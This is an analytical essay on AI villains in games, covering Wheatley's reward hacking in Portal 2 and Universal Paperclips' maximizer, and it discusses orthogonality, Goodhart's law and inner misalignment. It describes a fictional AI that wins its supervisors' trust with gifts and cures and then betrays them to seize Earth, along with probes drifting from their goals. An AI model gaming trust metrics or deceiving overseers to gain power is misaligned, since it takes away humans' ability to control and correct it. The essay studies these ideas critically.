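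The effect Short describes also depends on the player losing. One reader replied that he had won on his first attempt with ten seconds left, and another that he was too busy fighting to listen. Short agreed that her experience was probably unusual, since she was new to the controller. The repetition seems to be an unplanned side effect of difficulty, but it shows how a game can make a speech sink in without making it longer.

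### Wheatley and the testing reward

*Portal 2* (2011) takes place many years later. Wheatley, a talkative core with a single eye, wakes Chell because the laboratory's reactor is failing and he wants help to escape. They accidentally revive GLaDOS, who puts Chell back to work. In Portal Wiki's *Portal 2 developer commentary*, a designer says that playtesters found GLaDOS's original, harsher insults gruelling so early in the game, so the writers had her anger build more slowly. Chell and Wheatley eventually disable her weapons and replace her with Wheatley, who gains control of her body and the whole laboratory.

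Wheatley, whom Chell has now put in charge, calls a lift to take her to the surface, then changes his mind. GLaDOS, whom he has plugged into a potato battery, tells him that Aperture's engineers built him as an "intelligence dampening sphere" and attached him to her so that a constant stream of bad ideas would make her less dangerous. He was a safety device like the morality core, but he was supposed to limit how well GLaDOS could do anything, while the core was supposed to limit what she would do. Neither device addressed her wish to test people.

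GLaDOS's body also rewards whoever controls it with a burst of pleasure whenever a subject completes a test. Combine OverWiki describes this as a hard-wired response meant to encourage testing. Wheatley soon craves the pleasure and calls the craving "the itch". With Chell out of reach, he fixes gun turrets to cubes, hoping that they will walk onto the buttons and complete tests without a human. They are very bad at it, even when he shouts at them. When Chell comes back, he makes her solve tests for him.

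According to *portal 2 wiki*, Wheatley's pleasure weakens as Chell solves more tests, so he makes them more complicated by smashing GLaDOS's old chambers together. When that no longer satisfies him, he decides to kill Chell and GLaDOS.

Aperture presumably wanted to learn something from its tests, but the body rewards a completed test whether or not anyone learns anything. AI researchers call it "reward hacking" when a system gets a reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, and a box that solves its own test is a good example. The pleasure also fades, so Wheatley needs harder and harder tests to feel as good as he did before, much like an addict. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer always seeks more paperclips without needing a fading pleasure to drive it.

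Wheatley is also far worse than a maximizer at protecting what he wants. When the reactor is close to exploding, which would end all testing, he switches off the alarms. Bostrom's argument that almost any goal gives a machine reason to preserve itself assumes a reasonably competent machine, and Wheatley's makers designed him to be incompetent.

The player supplies Wheatley's reward. Solving a chamber is satisfying, but it also feeds his craving, and players can't refuse because they can reach him only by completing his tests.

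Combine OverWiki leaves open whether the body corrupts whoever controls it. Wheatley is friendly before he takes it over and sorry afterwards, and GLaDOS is kinder while she is stuck in the potato. But Wheatley lets slip some contempt for humans early on, and in the last fight he boasts that five earlier test subjects died helping him. The designers' commentary suggests a practical reason for the kinder GLaDOS. Playtesters hated being scolded by a potato on their gun and wanted to tear it off, so the writers had to make her more human. Her human past also had a practical origin. The writers wanted an assistant for Aperture's founder to talk to, gave the part to McLain to save money, and then saw that this assistant, Caroline, could become GLaDOS's origin.

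Chell opens a portal on the Moon, and the vacuum pulls Wheatley into space. GLaDOS takes her body back, rescues Chell and lets her go. In PC Gamer's *Erik Wolpaw on Portal 2's ending*, Wolpaw says that GLaDOS "learns a lesson and promptly deletes it".

### GLaDOS as a monstrous mother

In a 2020 article in *Games and Culture*, Stephanie Harkin interprets GLaDOS as an emotionally abusive mother. She draws on the psychoanalyst Julia Kristeva's idea of abjection, roughly the horror people feel at what they had to push away to become separate selves, beginning with the mother's body. According to the summary in *Analyzing the antagonist; how Portal's GLaDoS echoes patriarchal values*, Harkin connects GLaDOS with the soothing female voices of computer assistants and describes how her authority turns into abuse as Chell rebels. GLaDOS's voice becomes deeper and more seductive when the morality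 core comes off, and Harkin interprets this as presenting female sexuality as something to contain. She concludes that GLaDOS was an achievement for mothers in games but still belongs to a tradition that presents powerful women as a threat.

This explains much of how GLaDOS talks. Her insults are often about being unloved or adopted, and she treats Chell's leaving as a personal betrayal. The game's own captions describe the new voice as "more seductive", and Jeremy Bennett, who worked on the art, said the final design conveyed both her power and her femininity. Wolpaw gave a more ordinary explanation when someone asked why both main characters were female, saying of GLaDOS that "we knew an actress". Harkin could still be right, since a game can repeat an old pattern without anyone intending it.

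Harkin's reading explains less about why GLaDOS runs tests at all, or why her safeguards fail. Wheatley is also hard to fit into it. He has a man's voice and nothing motherly about him, yet once he is in GLaDOS's body he keeps Chell prisoner, makes her solve tests and tries to kill her, as GLaDOS did. The reward and power that come with the body explain his behavior more easily than motherhood does.

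### What the jokes do

Some of GLaDOS's jokes are accurate warnings. Before the last chambers she says "you will be baked, and then there will be cake", and most players probably laugh, but she does plan to bake them. Her officialese makes threats sound like the small print that people have learned to ignore. The comedy also kept people listening. Wolpaw and Swift had playtesters retell the story after each session and usually cut whatever the playtesters hadn't cared about, so the remaining lines were ones people took in.

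The humour also makes the danger easier to dismiss. Swift said the team wanted players to leave the game smiling, which limits how frightening GLaDOS can be. She controls the whole building but fails to kill the player character, partly because she keeps talking. People who draw on the game for ideas about real machines, as researchers did when they used *Portal* clips in a study of public beliefs about AI, are using a villain written to entertain.

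Wheatley was harder to balance because the developers wanted him to remain a bumbling idiot but needed him to be dangerous enough for a tense ending. The reactor supplies most of the danger, and it shows that a foolish machine in charge of something important can be as deadly as a clever one. By then, though, the designers had grown so fond of him that killing him seemed too severe.

Wheatley ends the game drifting in space, wishing he could apologise to Chell. Wolpaw had always wanted a boss monster to say sorry and mean it. His interviewer at PC Gamer thought Wheatley didn't sound sincere. Wolpaw insisted that Wheatley was, then admitted that he might not be.

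## How Universal Paperclips makes the player a maximizer

In *Portal 2*, players solve tests that feed Wheatley's craving without sharing it, whereas in *Universal Paperclips* they play as the AI. The game runs in a web browser and consists almost entirely of plain text, numbers and buttons. It opens with a count of zero and a button labelled "Make Paperclip", and each click adds one. By the end, several hours later, the player has made 30 septendecillion paperclips (a 3 followed by 55 zeros), and the universe contains nothing else.

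### A weekend project

Frank Lantz was director of New York University's Game Center when he released Universal Paperclips on 9 October 2017. He started the game to learn JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, and planned to spend a weekend on it, but it took him nine months. He made most of it himself, and GamesBeat's *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips* describes it as a solo project. His wife Hilary Lantz, a software designer, worked out the equations for the game's growth, and the game designer Bennett Foddy built the space battles near the end.

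Lantz chose to make a clicker game, or incremental game, partly because he liked that other people considered the genre "garbage". Some early clicker games were jokes. Bogost's *Cow Clicker* (2010) mocked the Facebook games of the time by letting players click on a cow once every six hours. According to *50 Years of Text Games*, Lantz found it interesting and had ideas for making it more fun, and Bogost had to tell him that it wasn't supposed to be fun.

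Lantz took the theme from Bostrom's paperclip maximizer. Incremental games already give the player a number to raise, so he had to work out what else must happen for that number to keep rising.

### The business

In the first stage, the player runs a small company that makes paperclips out of wire, sells them, and spends the money on more wire. The main decision early on is the price. At the start, public demand in per cent is roughly 8 divided by the price in dollars. A price of 25 cents gives 32 per cent, as a screen reproduced in 50 Years of Text Games shows, and 6 cents would give about 133 per cent. A player who runs out of both wire and money can beg for another spool, so the company cannot go bankrupt.

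Machines called AutoClippers soon do the clicking, and the player spends more time choosing upgrades. Several of these increase customer demand without changing the paperclips. According to the player-written Universal Paperclips Wiki, a slogan makes marketing 50 per cent more effective and a jingle doubles its effectiveness, while taking over a rival firm multiplies demand by five and a full monopoly multiplies it by ten. If the effects combine as their descriptions suggest, these four upgrades raise demand 150-fold.

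Buying the jingle unlocks Hypno Harmonics, which uses "neuro-resonant frequencies to influence consumer behavior". It's the first purchase that should worry players, but it appears in the same list as the jingle and looks like a better version of it.

As Schmalzer points out, the screen shows only what matters for making paperclips, so players see the world through the machine's interests from the first click. A writer for Vice wonders what a world with 30,000 per cent demand for paperclips would look like, and whether people there live in paperclip houses, but players can't find out.

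Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* observes that players have to retrain themselves early on to maximise paperclips instead of wealth. Wealth is only an instrumental goal for the machine, but most players have years of practice at treating it as the way to win. Experienced players on the wiki advise spending all remaining money near the end of this stage and then selling nothing more, because money is about to become worthless and unsold paperclips will be useful as building material.

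### What trust buys

After 2,000 paperclips, the message "Trust-Constrained Self-Modification enabled" appears. The machine's human supervisors, whom the player never sees, allow it more computing power as it earns their trust. Each point of trust lets the machine add one processor or one unit of memory. Processors produce "operations", which the machine spends on research, and each unit of memory stores 1,000 of them. Once the memory is full, the spare processing can produce a second currency called creativity.

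50 Years of Text Games prints the line of code that sets the speed of creativity. For p processors it is:

log10(p) × p^1.1 + p − 1

Doubling the processors from ten to twenty multiplies the speed by two and a half, from about 21.6 to about 54.1. Each added processor increases the speed by more than the last one did, so the player gains a lot by getting smarter, which is one of Bostrom's instrumental goals.

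Making paperclips earns some trust, but less and less. According to the Universal Paperclips Wiki, points arrive at 3,000 paperclips, then 5,000, 8,000 and 13,000, with each milestone the sum of the two before it. The machine has ten points from this source at 89,000 paperclips and thirty at 1.3 billion. Reaching a hundred this way would take about 570 sextillion paperclips, or 18 billion years at a million per second. So a player who wants trust soon looks for other ways to please people:

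| Purchase | Price | Trust gained |
|---|---|---|
| A limerick | 10 creativity | 1 |
| A cure for male baldness | 20,000 operations | 20 |
| A cure for cancer | 25,000 operations | 10 |
| World peace | 30,000 operations and 15,000 yomi | 12 |
| An end to global warming | 50,000 operations and 4,500 yomi | 15 |
| A first gift to the supervisors | $500,000 | 1 |

(Yomi is a third currency, which the machine earns by simulating tournaments between game-playing strategies.)

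Curing baldness earns the most trust for the work of any project on the list, with twice the trust of curing cancer for less work. This is partly a joke about people, but players who compare the projects this way are also looking at cancer as the machine does. A friend who was playing the game texted Rhizome's writer late one night, "I can cure cancer soon".

Before buying any of the four big cures, the player has to buy Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which gives one point of trust. The name comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The machine has apparently worked out what humanity would want in this sense, and it uses that knowledge to choose gifts for people. This illustrates the orthogonality thesis well, because understanding human values does not change the machine's goal.

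The four cures bring most players to about 80 trust. Players can get the rest by giving the supervisors gifts of money, each twice as large as the one before. Nine gifts cost $255.5 million in total.

All of this goes toward the HypnoDrones, which the game describes as "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors". Designing them takes 70,000 operations, which requires about 70 units of memory, or somewhat fewer if the player uses the game's quantum computer cleverly. The supervisors have granted that memory in return for cures and cash. Releasing the drones uses up 100 trust, and the player loses any trust left over.

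This resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn more closely than most of what SHODAN does. The machine is helpful for as long as it needs people's permission, and the help is real. It doesn't insult anyone or pretend to be someone else. But Bostrom's machine would plan the betrayal from the start, which a first-time player usually doesn't do. They buy the drones because the drones are next on the list. Another text from Rhizome's friend read "I'm going to release some drones and then I think it'll all be over". The player can plan the betrayal only on a second playthrough, when they already know about the drones as they cure cancer.

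The game also makes the takeover easy. Nobody asks what the drones do or tries to switch the machine off. Self-preservation, usually the first instrumental goal people mention, doesn't come up in the first stage.

### Six octillion grams

When the player releases the drones, the game displays a message that "all of the resources of Earth are now available for clip production". The price, demand and money disappear, and there is no message about what has happened to the people.

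50 Years of Text Games reproduces the function in the game's source code that adds a processor. The function checks a variable named humanFlag. Once this is zero, adding a processor uses up a "gift" from the machine's own swarm of drones instead of depending on human trust, though the player still presses the same button and gets the same processor.

In the second stage, the player converts the planet into paperclips. Harvester drones collect matter, wire drones turn it into wire, factories turn the wire into paperclips, and solar farms power all of them. Everything is built from paperclips, so the player has to use paperclips to make more. Available matter starts at 6 octillion grams, about the mass of the Earth. It must include everyone who lived there, but players are unlikely to think about that while trying to keep the factories powered. A factory needs 200 megawatts, a drone needs 1,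 and a solar farm supplies 50.

Using up the Earth looks hopeless at first. On one recorded screen, the player has 2,296 harvester drones gathering 4.8 quadrillion grams a second, and at that rate the rest of the planet would last about 39,000 years. But the same screen shows that the next upgrade comes at 5,000 drones, and according to the Universal Paperclips Wiki, it makes every drone 1,000 times more effective. That would cut the time to about 39 years even without extra drones, and later upgrades cut it to minutes. Many people find exponential growth hard to picture. In the game, they watch the remaining matter barely shrink for a long time and then run out while they're busy with something else.

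Growth in the game isn't steady. Vice describes bottlenecks, dead ends and long dull waits, and warns that the wrong upgrades can leave a player with nothing to do but let the game run for days. Goals that once helped can also get in the way. In the first stage, for example, demand can outrun supply, and the shortages reduce income. Bostrom's outline of the paperclip machine leaves out these problems. Players learn that even with a single final goal, they have to keep deciding which of a dozen smaller goals matters most.

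In this stage, the drones can become bored if the player sets them to thinking after the matter has run out, and they stay idle until the player spends 10,000 creativity on entertaining them. The player can also spend a million creativity to continue the limerick that earned a point of trust in the first stage with "If is follows ought, it'll do what they thought", though by then nobody is left to read it.

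### Probes that change their minds

Leaving Earth takes 5 octillion paperclips, most of what the planet can supply. In the third stage, the player builds probes that copy themselves. Each one takes 100 quadrillion paperclips, and the player designs them by dividing points among abilities such as speed, exploration, self-replication and protection from hazards. The points are again called trust, but now the machine gives it to its probes.

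Probes with very little trust are useless because dust and radiation destroy them faster than they can copy themselves. Players on the game's wiki suggest starting with about ten points of trust, six for protection and four for copying. More points make the probes faster and better at building their own factories and drones, but each increase also brings up the message "WARNING: Risk of value drift increased". Value drift is the game's term for probes no longer caring about paperclips. These probes become "drifters" and eventually attack.

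A late-game screen in 50 Years of Text Games shows the scale of this rebellion. The player has launched 2,385 probes, which have had 77.6 octillion descendants. Hazards have destroyed 8.8 octillion of them, combat has destroyed 1.16 octillion, and 5.9 octillion have defected, about 7.6 per cent of all the probes that ever existed. The player still has 61.7 octillion loyal probes. As long as the swarm doubles quickly enough, it often makes sense to accept some rebellion.

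Vice points out that the player is now in the position the supervisors were in earlier. They gave the player's machine more power because it got more done that way, and the player does the same with the probes. The supervisors lost everything because the machine waited to turn on them until it had enough trust to take the whole Earth at once. The probes rebel a few at a time, so the player loses a fraction and carries on.

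A real maximizer might not have this problem. Bostrom expects such a machine to want to keep its goal, so it would presumably take great trouble to copy it exactly. The game has no explanation for why copying fails. The last stage needs an enemy to be dramatic, and few candidates are left after the end of humanity. But the rule isn't absurd, because the machine's makers failed to build something that wanted what they wanted, and the machine now has to solve the same problem for octillions of probes that it can't supervise.

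According to the Universal Paperclips Wiki's *Combat*, fighting starts soon after there are a million drifters, and the player's probes can't defend themselves until the player buys the ability. Foddy's battles then appear as swarms of tiny moving dots. The player can name each battle for 225,000 creativity and, for 50 nonillion paperclips, among other things, build a Monument to the Driftwar Fallen, which earns honour, another currency.

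Players can lose track of who they are fighting. PCGamesInsider.biz describes the player's drones as defeating "other galactic races", but the enemies, called drifters, are the machine's own descendants.

### The offer from the Emperor of Drift

When the probes have explored the whole universe and turned all its matter into paperclips, the Emperor of Drift sends a message in seven parts, each listed among the upgrades as if it were for sale. The drifters admit that they have lost, but say that the machine has run out of matter and therefore of purpose, while they, its "noisy children", have too many purposes. They offer it exile in a new world, where it can go on making paperclips, if it leaves them what remains of this one.

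If the player accepts, the game restarts with a small bonus. The player can choose a neighbouring universe, where demand for paperclips is 10 per cent higher, or a simulated universe, where creativity grows 10 per cent faster.

If the player refuses, the drifters disappear and the only matter left is the machine itself. The player takes apart the probes, the drones, the factories, the strategy engine, the quantum computer, the processors and finally the memory, and recovers a little wire or a few more paperclips from each. The panels that filled the screen over the past few hours vanish one after another. At the end, only the original button and a short length of wire remain. According to Schmalzer, the player has 120 clicks left to make.

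In this ending the player acts out Bostrom's point that a maximizer values staying alive only as a means to its goal, which is hard to believe when he explains it. Once its parts are worth more as paperclips than as tools, it should take itself apart without hesitating. SHODAN would never do this, because she cares about herself, and neither would most villains.

A maximizer would not necessarily refuse, however. The scraps of its body would make very few paperclips compared with a new universe of matter. Vice interprets accepting as giving up on the goal and agreeing to treat it as a game. But a machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible, wherever they were, might well accept if it could trust the drifters to leave the old paperclips alone. A machine that cared only about this universe would refuse. The simulated universe should appeal only to a machine that wanted the paperclip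 count to rise whether or not the paperclips were real, much as Wheatley wanted his tests completed by any means available. The goal "make paperclips" therefore doesn't settle the last decision, although it seemed clear until then.

The final count is too large for JavaScript to track exactly. JavaScript stores whole numbers exactly only up to about nine quadrillion, and beyond that it keeps only the leading digits. Near 30 septendecillion, the next larger number it can store is more than 5 duodecillion away (a 5 followed by 39 zeros), so adding one paperclip doesn't change the stored total. When players dismantle everything to make the last few paperclips, those paperclips appear on the screen only because Lantz wrote code that overwrites individual digits of the displayed total.

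### Schmalzer and the machine zone

Schmalzer argues that the player and the computer come to think the same way. He starts from the scholar Ted Friedman's claim that computer games teach people to "think like a computer", because a program's rules are fixed and players have to learn to work within them. A game's fiction usually disguises this. Someone who learns the enemies' routes in *Super Mario Bros.* is learning a program, but the game presents those enemies as turtles. The fiction of *Universal Paperclips* hides much less, since the player has to follow the same instruction as the machine. Schmalzer concludes that both become the Paperclip Maximizer.

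He finds support in small details of the screen. The messages at the top follow a ">" sign, which in the DOS operating system and old text adventures meant the computer was waiting for a typed command. In *Universal Paperclips* the player can't type there, and the program fills in the line itself.

To explain how the player gets absorbed, Schmalzer borrows the idea of the "machine zone" from Natasha Dow Schüll's 2012 study of slot-machine gamblers. The gamblers use the term for a trance in which their worries and even their awareness of their bodies fade, and the machine seems to be playing by itself. Schmalzer thinks incremental games produce something similar. They have a steady rhythm, and the growth keeps accelerating, so the excitement doesn't wear off. The player also has less and less to do. After a while the count rises even when they've left the room, and they may still be thinking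 about it.

Schmalzer qualifies this. In his view, the player and the computer also withdraw from each other, because neither can experience what the other is like from the inside. The buttons, labels and written-out numbers are there for a human, since a paperclip machine wouldn't need to read its own thoughts on a screen. He therefore treats the game as a comment on how people and computers work together, more than as a true picture of what it is to be a computer.

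The qualification could go further, because "the computer" in this argument refers to two things. One is the computer on the player's desk, which adds up numbers and has no goals. The other is the machine in the story, which has a goal and pursues it with plans that all come from the player. If the player walks away for a week, the paperclip count may rise a great deal, but nobody will cure cancer or release a drone. It therefore seems more accurate to say that the player supplies the maximizer's intelligence than that the player takes on the computer's way of thinking.

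The wiki's strategy guide gives some idea of how much thought people have put into the game. In it, players have worked out that the first stage takes three to five hours at a relaxed pace but less than one with the right purchases in the right order, and they explain when to take down factories to build drones that will think instead of work. This is the kind of planning Bostrom calls intelligence. The machine zone, a gambler's trance, probably describes the game's long waits well but not the decisions between them.

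### An intelligent player with an arbitrary goal

Lantz's own account of the game leaves more room for planning. In an interview that 50 Years of Text Games quotes, he tells the player that "you're not stupid", and yet "you are completely and utterly entranced by this arbitrary goal". The player is thus an example of the orthogonality thesis, since an intelligent person can spend an evening pursuing something as silly as paperclips, and a brilliant machine could do the same.

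The game works as a demonstration of the thesis up to a point, because the player puts a lot of thought into an end they didn't choose and couldn't justify. But the thesis is about final goals, and Lantz adds in the same interview that people make the number go up because it's fun. For the player, then, making paperclips is an instrumental goal, and the final goal is something like enjoyment or finding out what happens. Once the game stops offering that, they can close the tab even if half the universe is still unconverted, whereas a maximizer would have no such reason to stop.

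Players also bring feelings to the game that the machine wouldn't have. Vice's writer felt fear and grief while taking the machine apart, and a friend of the writer messaged "Hold my hand?" as the universe began to run out. Both were as caught up in the game as anyone, but neither responded to the end as a maximizer would. This supports Schmalzer's qualification better than his main argument.

Lantz compares playing a game to looking at a painting, where people can become completely absorbed and then lean back and notice how looking works. He hoped players would become absorbed in a goal that somebody else invented, then step back and notice what that devotion is like. A player who does this may decide that the goal wasn't worth the time, whereas a paperclip maximizer could examine its goal just as carefully but would judge any change to it by how many paperclips would result.

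## What Universal Paperclips did for public understanding

Lantz partly credits his game's success to its timing, saying there was "just enough public discussion of A.I. safety in the air." According to Wired, about 450,000 people played *Universal Paperclips* in its first 11 days, and most of them finished it, which takes several hours. *On mouse clicks and paperclips*, a Eurogamer article from April 2018, reports about 1.2 million players, and 50 Years of Text Games later put the number at two million.

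These figures are rough. The 1.2 million is Lantz's own count, 50 Years of Text Games doesn't explain where the two million comes from, and a count for a free web page may well include people who clicked a few times and left. Even so, far more people have probably played the game than have read Bostrom's paper.

### What the press told readers

Many articles about the game also explained the thought experiment behind it. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* contrasts Bostrom's idea with films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, explaining that a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal could wipe out humanity without being hostile to it. This accurately summarizes Bostrom's main point, and it reached people who had only come for a silly game.

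The article then wrongly adds that such a machine "might not realize" how much harm it was causing. Bostrom's machine could know exactly what it was doing to people and carry on, because the harm doesn't count against its goal. In the game, the AI works out what humanity wants well before it releases the HypnoDrones. A reader who thinks the danger comes from ignorance would expect a smarter machine to be safer, but the orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect that.

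Another Business Insider article, *This addictive free paperclip game is also a terrifying lesson*, draws a different lesson from the game. It describes how the AutoClippers and the automatic wire buyer soon do the job better than the player. That is a worry about people losing their jobs to automation, whereas Bostrom was worried about people dying.

Other writers were less sure what to make of the game. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Paperclips is a scary clicker game about an ambitious AI*, the reviewer has pushed demand for paperclips to 886 per cent and wonders whether society is collapsing from paperclip mania or the AI is keeping people just alive enough to go on buying. The second guess is too hopeful, since the AI stops selling paperclips once it deploys drones. Emanuel Maiberg wrote for Vice that he was embarrassed by how much he enjoyed the game and couldn't figure out what Lantz was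 trying to say.

Yudkowsky, the AI theorist whose idea the game borrows for one of its upgrades, praised it in Wired for helping people understand what it is like to be "something that's very, very, very not human". He also liked that the AI is clever enough to hold back its drones until it is ready, which avoids a long war with humanity. By that standard, SHODAN's strategy is poor because she threatens the player from the first deck onwards.

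### What Lantz meant by it

Lantz told GamesBeat that he followed the debate about AI safety with a lot of interest and thought it would make a perfect theme for a clicker game. But he didn't set out to warn anyone. In Bailiwick Express' *A browser game about AI making paperclips*, he calls himself an optimist and says many people misunderstand Bostrom, whose point was that a disaster is possible, not that it is likely.

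That fits the orthogonality thesis better than the instrumental convergence thesis, where Bostrom does predict how most such machines would behave.

Lantz thought of the game as a kind of music, made of pattern, repetition and variation, with the story as the vocals. In PCGamesInsider.biz's *Going where no clicker game has gone before*, he says he had no specific message and calls the game "playable philosophy". But he built it around a betrayal he had in mind from the beginning, in which the player would cure cancer and bring about world peace to prove the machine's loyalty, then "throw all of it under the bus".

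### What players could learn

Players who finish the game have seen the pursuit of a harmless-sounding goal use up the universe. They have also learned, partly from their own behaviour, that this takes no malice, since few of them release the drones out of dislike for humanity.

The game also gives players some feel for exponential growth. Lantz says human brains aren't suited to understanding it, but that a clicker game lets people hold it in their fingers and "feel the weight of it". The best example is a counter in the last stage that shows how much of the universe the probes have explored. A friend of Vice's writer watched it stay at 0.000000000000% for a long time before it moved.

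Suppose the explored share of the universe doubles at a steady rate. It takes about 40 doublings to grow from the first visible amount, a trillionth of a per cent, to 1 per cent, and fewer than seven more to reach 100 per cent. A player who first checks the counter at 1 per cent would think the probes had barely started, though about six-sevenths of those doublings would already be over.

This is a real insight about exponential growth, but players can't learn from it whether AI will grow this way, because Lantz chose the numbers. *Cookie Clicker*, an earlier game in the same genre, uses similar curves for what Vice's *This Game About Paperclips Will Make You Ponder the Apocalypse* calls "an absurdist joke about cookies", and players don't treat those curves as a forecast for real bakeries.

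The game is also an unusual way to get people to spend time on human extinction, a subject many would rather avoid. It does this partly by not showing the deaths. The first article from Business Insider ends by asking readers to remember that they are "essentially simulating the total extinction and eradication of humanity", evidently because the writer thought players might forget. Showing the deaths would make the stakes clearer, but fewer people might play to the end.

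Players learn least about how anyone could prevent the disaster. Yudkowsky may be right that a machine that waits until it can win would not face a long fight. If so, its supervisors would have to act earlier, while it still needs their permission for each processor. At that stage in the game, the supervisors only grant trust and accept gifts, so players can't find out whether running tests or refusing a request would have helped.

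Rhizome's writer doubts the scenario for other reasons, asking how likely it is that an AI capable of such intricate planning would still misunderstand its creators' intentions. Like Business Insider's mistake, this objection treats the problem as one of understanding, but the machine in the game understands people well enough to win them over. The writer also suggests that a very intelligent AI would keep humans as a resource because it would see the value of minds so different from its own.

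People might be useful to a machine for a while, as they are in the game's first stage. But a machine that keeps people only because they are useful has no reason to keep them once it has something better. The player sees this within minutes, when AutoClippers replace their manual clicking.

### Reach and effect

None of this shows that players' beliefs about AI changed. No published study appears to have compared players' views of AI before and after playing. Schmalzer argues that players come to think like the machine, but he bases this on his interpretation of the game's rules and interface and didn't test it on players.

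One anecdote comes from a commenter on a newsletter about AI in films, who wrote that their "real revelation on AI safety" came from the paperclip thought experiment "(and game)". Because the commenter mentioned the game only in brackets, it is hard to say how much it contributed. It would also be hard to learn much from a survey of people who have already played. Players may have been curious about AI before they tried the game, and anyone who read about it in the press also read a plain explanation of the argument.

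A proper test would randomly assign people to play the game, read an article about the thought experiment or do something unrelated, and would question them again some weeks later. The comparison with the article matters most because if readers and players learned the same amount, the gameplay would have helped only by attracting people.

### Who chose the paperclips?

There is also a dispute over whether the game spread the right version of the idea. Lantz often visited LessWrong, an internet forum where people had discussed the paperclip maximizer for years. His game got little attention there at first, and a link that a user posted four days after its release drew no comments. But the forum's members have argued a good deal about what the thought experiment means, and have even renamed it. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* describes an AI whose goal is to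 fill the universe with tiny molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips.

The new name reflects a disagreement about how the machine got its goal. Outer misalignment means people give a machine the wrong goal. Inner misalignment means they try to give it one goal but it ends up with another.

*The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* illustrates the difference between outer and inner misalignment with a man, John, who gives instructions to a machine, Mary. Outer misalignment occurs when John fails to ask for what he really wants. If he asks for a million dollars and a holiday in Bali, and Mary ignores him and makes paperclips, that is inner misalignment. Inner misalignment is the harder problem because John can't solve it by choosing his words more carefully.

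On the inner reading, the developers want the machine to do something useful, and they train it by rewarding behaviour that looks right, without ever mentioning paperclips. But training passes on goals imprecisely, and the machine ends up with a goal that was only correlated with the right behaviour in training. Once it is powerful enough, it looks for the most efficient way to get as much of that thing as possible, which might happen to be a molecule bent roughly like a paperclip. For people who read the example this way, the point is that the result, whatever its exact shape, has no value even to someone with very broad ideas about what is worth having.

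In October 2022 Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that most people had misunderstood the paperclip example and drawn a lesson from it that was "false and not valuable". The LessWrong user No77e was baffled and asked, in *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* (2023), why the popular version appears nearly everywhere, including in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, if it's wrong. Another user wondered why anyone trying to save the world would let a misunderstanding of his best-known metaphor spread for a decade before correcting it in an unclear tweet.

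It isn't clear that the inner-misalignment reading came first. LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer* preserves older wordings of the forum's entry, which give different origins for the idea. One version credits Bostrom's 2003 paper, a later one conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and a still later one a message by Yudkowsky to a mailing list. The editors also first wrote that the original lesson was about inner misalignment, then softened this to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" that it was.

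Bostrom's words support the popular version better. In 2003 he blamed programmers who make a mistake in designing the machine's goals. He has since described the danger as giving an AI "an explicit goal" and summed up the moral as "be careful what you wish for". The two men may have used the same example to make different points.

*Universal Paperclips* follows Bostrom and opens inside a paperclip business, so players naturally assume that somebody wanted paperclips and built an AI to make them. Yudkowsky has described the popular misunderstanding as believing that the first such AI might appear in a paperclip factory and do what people had in mind, "but too much of it". This describes the game's first stage well. Yudkowsky's praise in 2017 doesn't contradict his later complaint, because he was praising the AI's strategy, which would be much the same however it got its goal.

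One reply to No77e partly defends the popular version. The reasoning is that people have to be extremely precise with a machine that does exactly what it is told, because it will otherwise "Goodhart" the goal. The term comes from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target.

The game's trust system is a good example of this. Trust is supposed to track whether the machine deserves more power, but the supervisors also award it for cures and cash, so the machine can collect trust without becoming more trustworthy. Their mistake is more believable than a company telling a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as it can.

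In another reply to No77e, a user pointed out that nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximizer, and thought that if developers did set a foolish goal, it would more likely be something like "happiness". The user added that people who reject the paperclip example as unrealistic may go on to reject the whole risk. This is probably the strongest reason to regret the game's success, because it introduced a great many people to the version of the risk that is easiest to dismiss.

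The factory version is also a poor match for present language models. Developers train these models first to predict text and then to behave in ways people approve of, and nobody can simply look up what goals they end up with. The closest parallel in the game is the drifting probes, which the player builds to make paperclips but which develop other goals. Players see this drift only as a warning and a count of lost probes, so they learn that a goal can change but not how it happens.

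### Corporations as paperclip machines

Many people think the game is about capitalism rather than AI. 50 Years of Text Games quotes one reviewer who found the parallel with capitalism "hard to escape", since financial markets already act as an intelligence that nobody controls. PCGamesInsider.biz saw the ending as the final result of consumerism. Rhizome calls Bostrom's thought experiment a horror story about accumulation, and complains that he criticises the race to build AI but not the economic system behind it.

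Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* compared companies with badly designed AI four years before the game came out. By January 2018 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang had also argued, in an essay for BuzzFeed, that the real danger to civilisation was runaway capitalism. Lantz admires Chiang, and told GamesBeat that while plotting the game he would ask himself what Chiang, Borges or Erik Wolpaw, who wrote GLaDOS, would do.

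Pacific Standard's *Clicker Games, Capitalism, and the End of Work* argues the case most fully. The player of a clicker game starts by doing the work, but soon becomes a manager who buys machines to do it and uses the proceeds to buy more. The player isn't exactly having fun but keeps going because the number keeps rising. Companies pursue their share price in the same way, ignoring what happens to everyone else. The author therefore thinks Bostrom didn't need to imagine anything, since corporations are "real-life paperclip machines". The games also leave out the people who buy the cookies, drugs and paperclips, and the author thinks most of us are now in their position.

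In the first stage of *Universal Paperclips*, the player sets prices, advertises, buys out rivals and trades shares, and can do all of it without thinking about AI. So, as procedural rhetoric, the first few hours of the game are at least as much about business as about machines.

The comparison with a corporation fits the second stage less well. Money vanishes from the screen when the drones go out, because profit was never the machine's goal. A company can do great damage, but it needs customers, workers and courts to enforce its contracts, and the people in those roles can object. The paperclip machine becomes most dangerous when it no longer needs anyone. Someone who concludes that AI would be no worse than a greedy corporation overlooks what happens after the first stage.

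Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to Chiang, accepts that capitalism and a paperclip maximizer both optimize for one thing and ignore most of what people value. But it argues that other processes do the same, such as evolution, which optimizes for reproduction, and politics, which optimizes for votes. Capitalism's existence is therefore no reason to think that a machine of the same kind couldn't exist.

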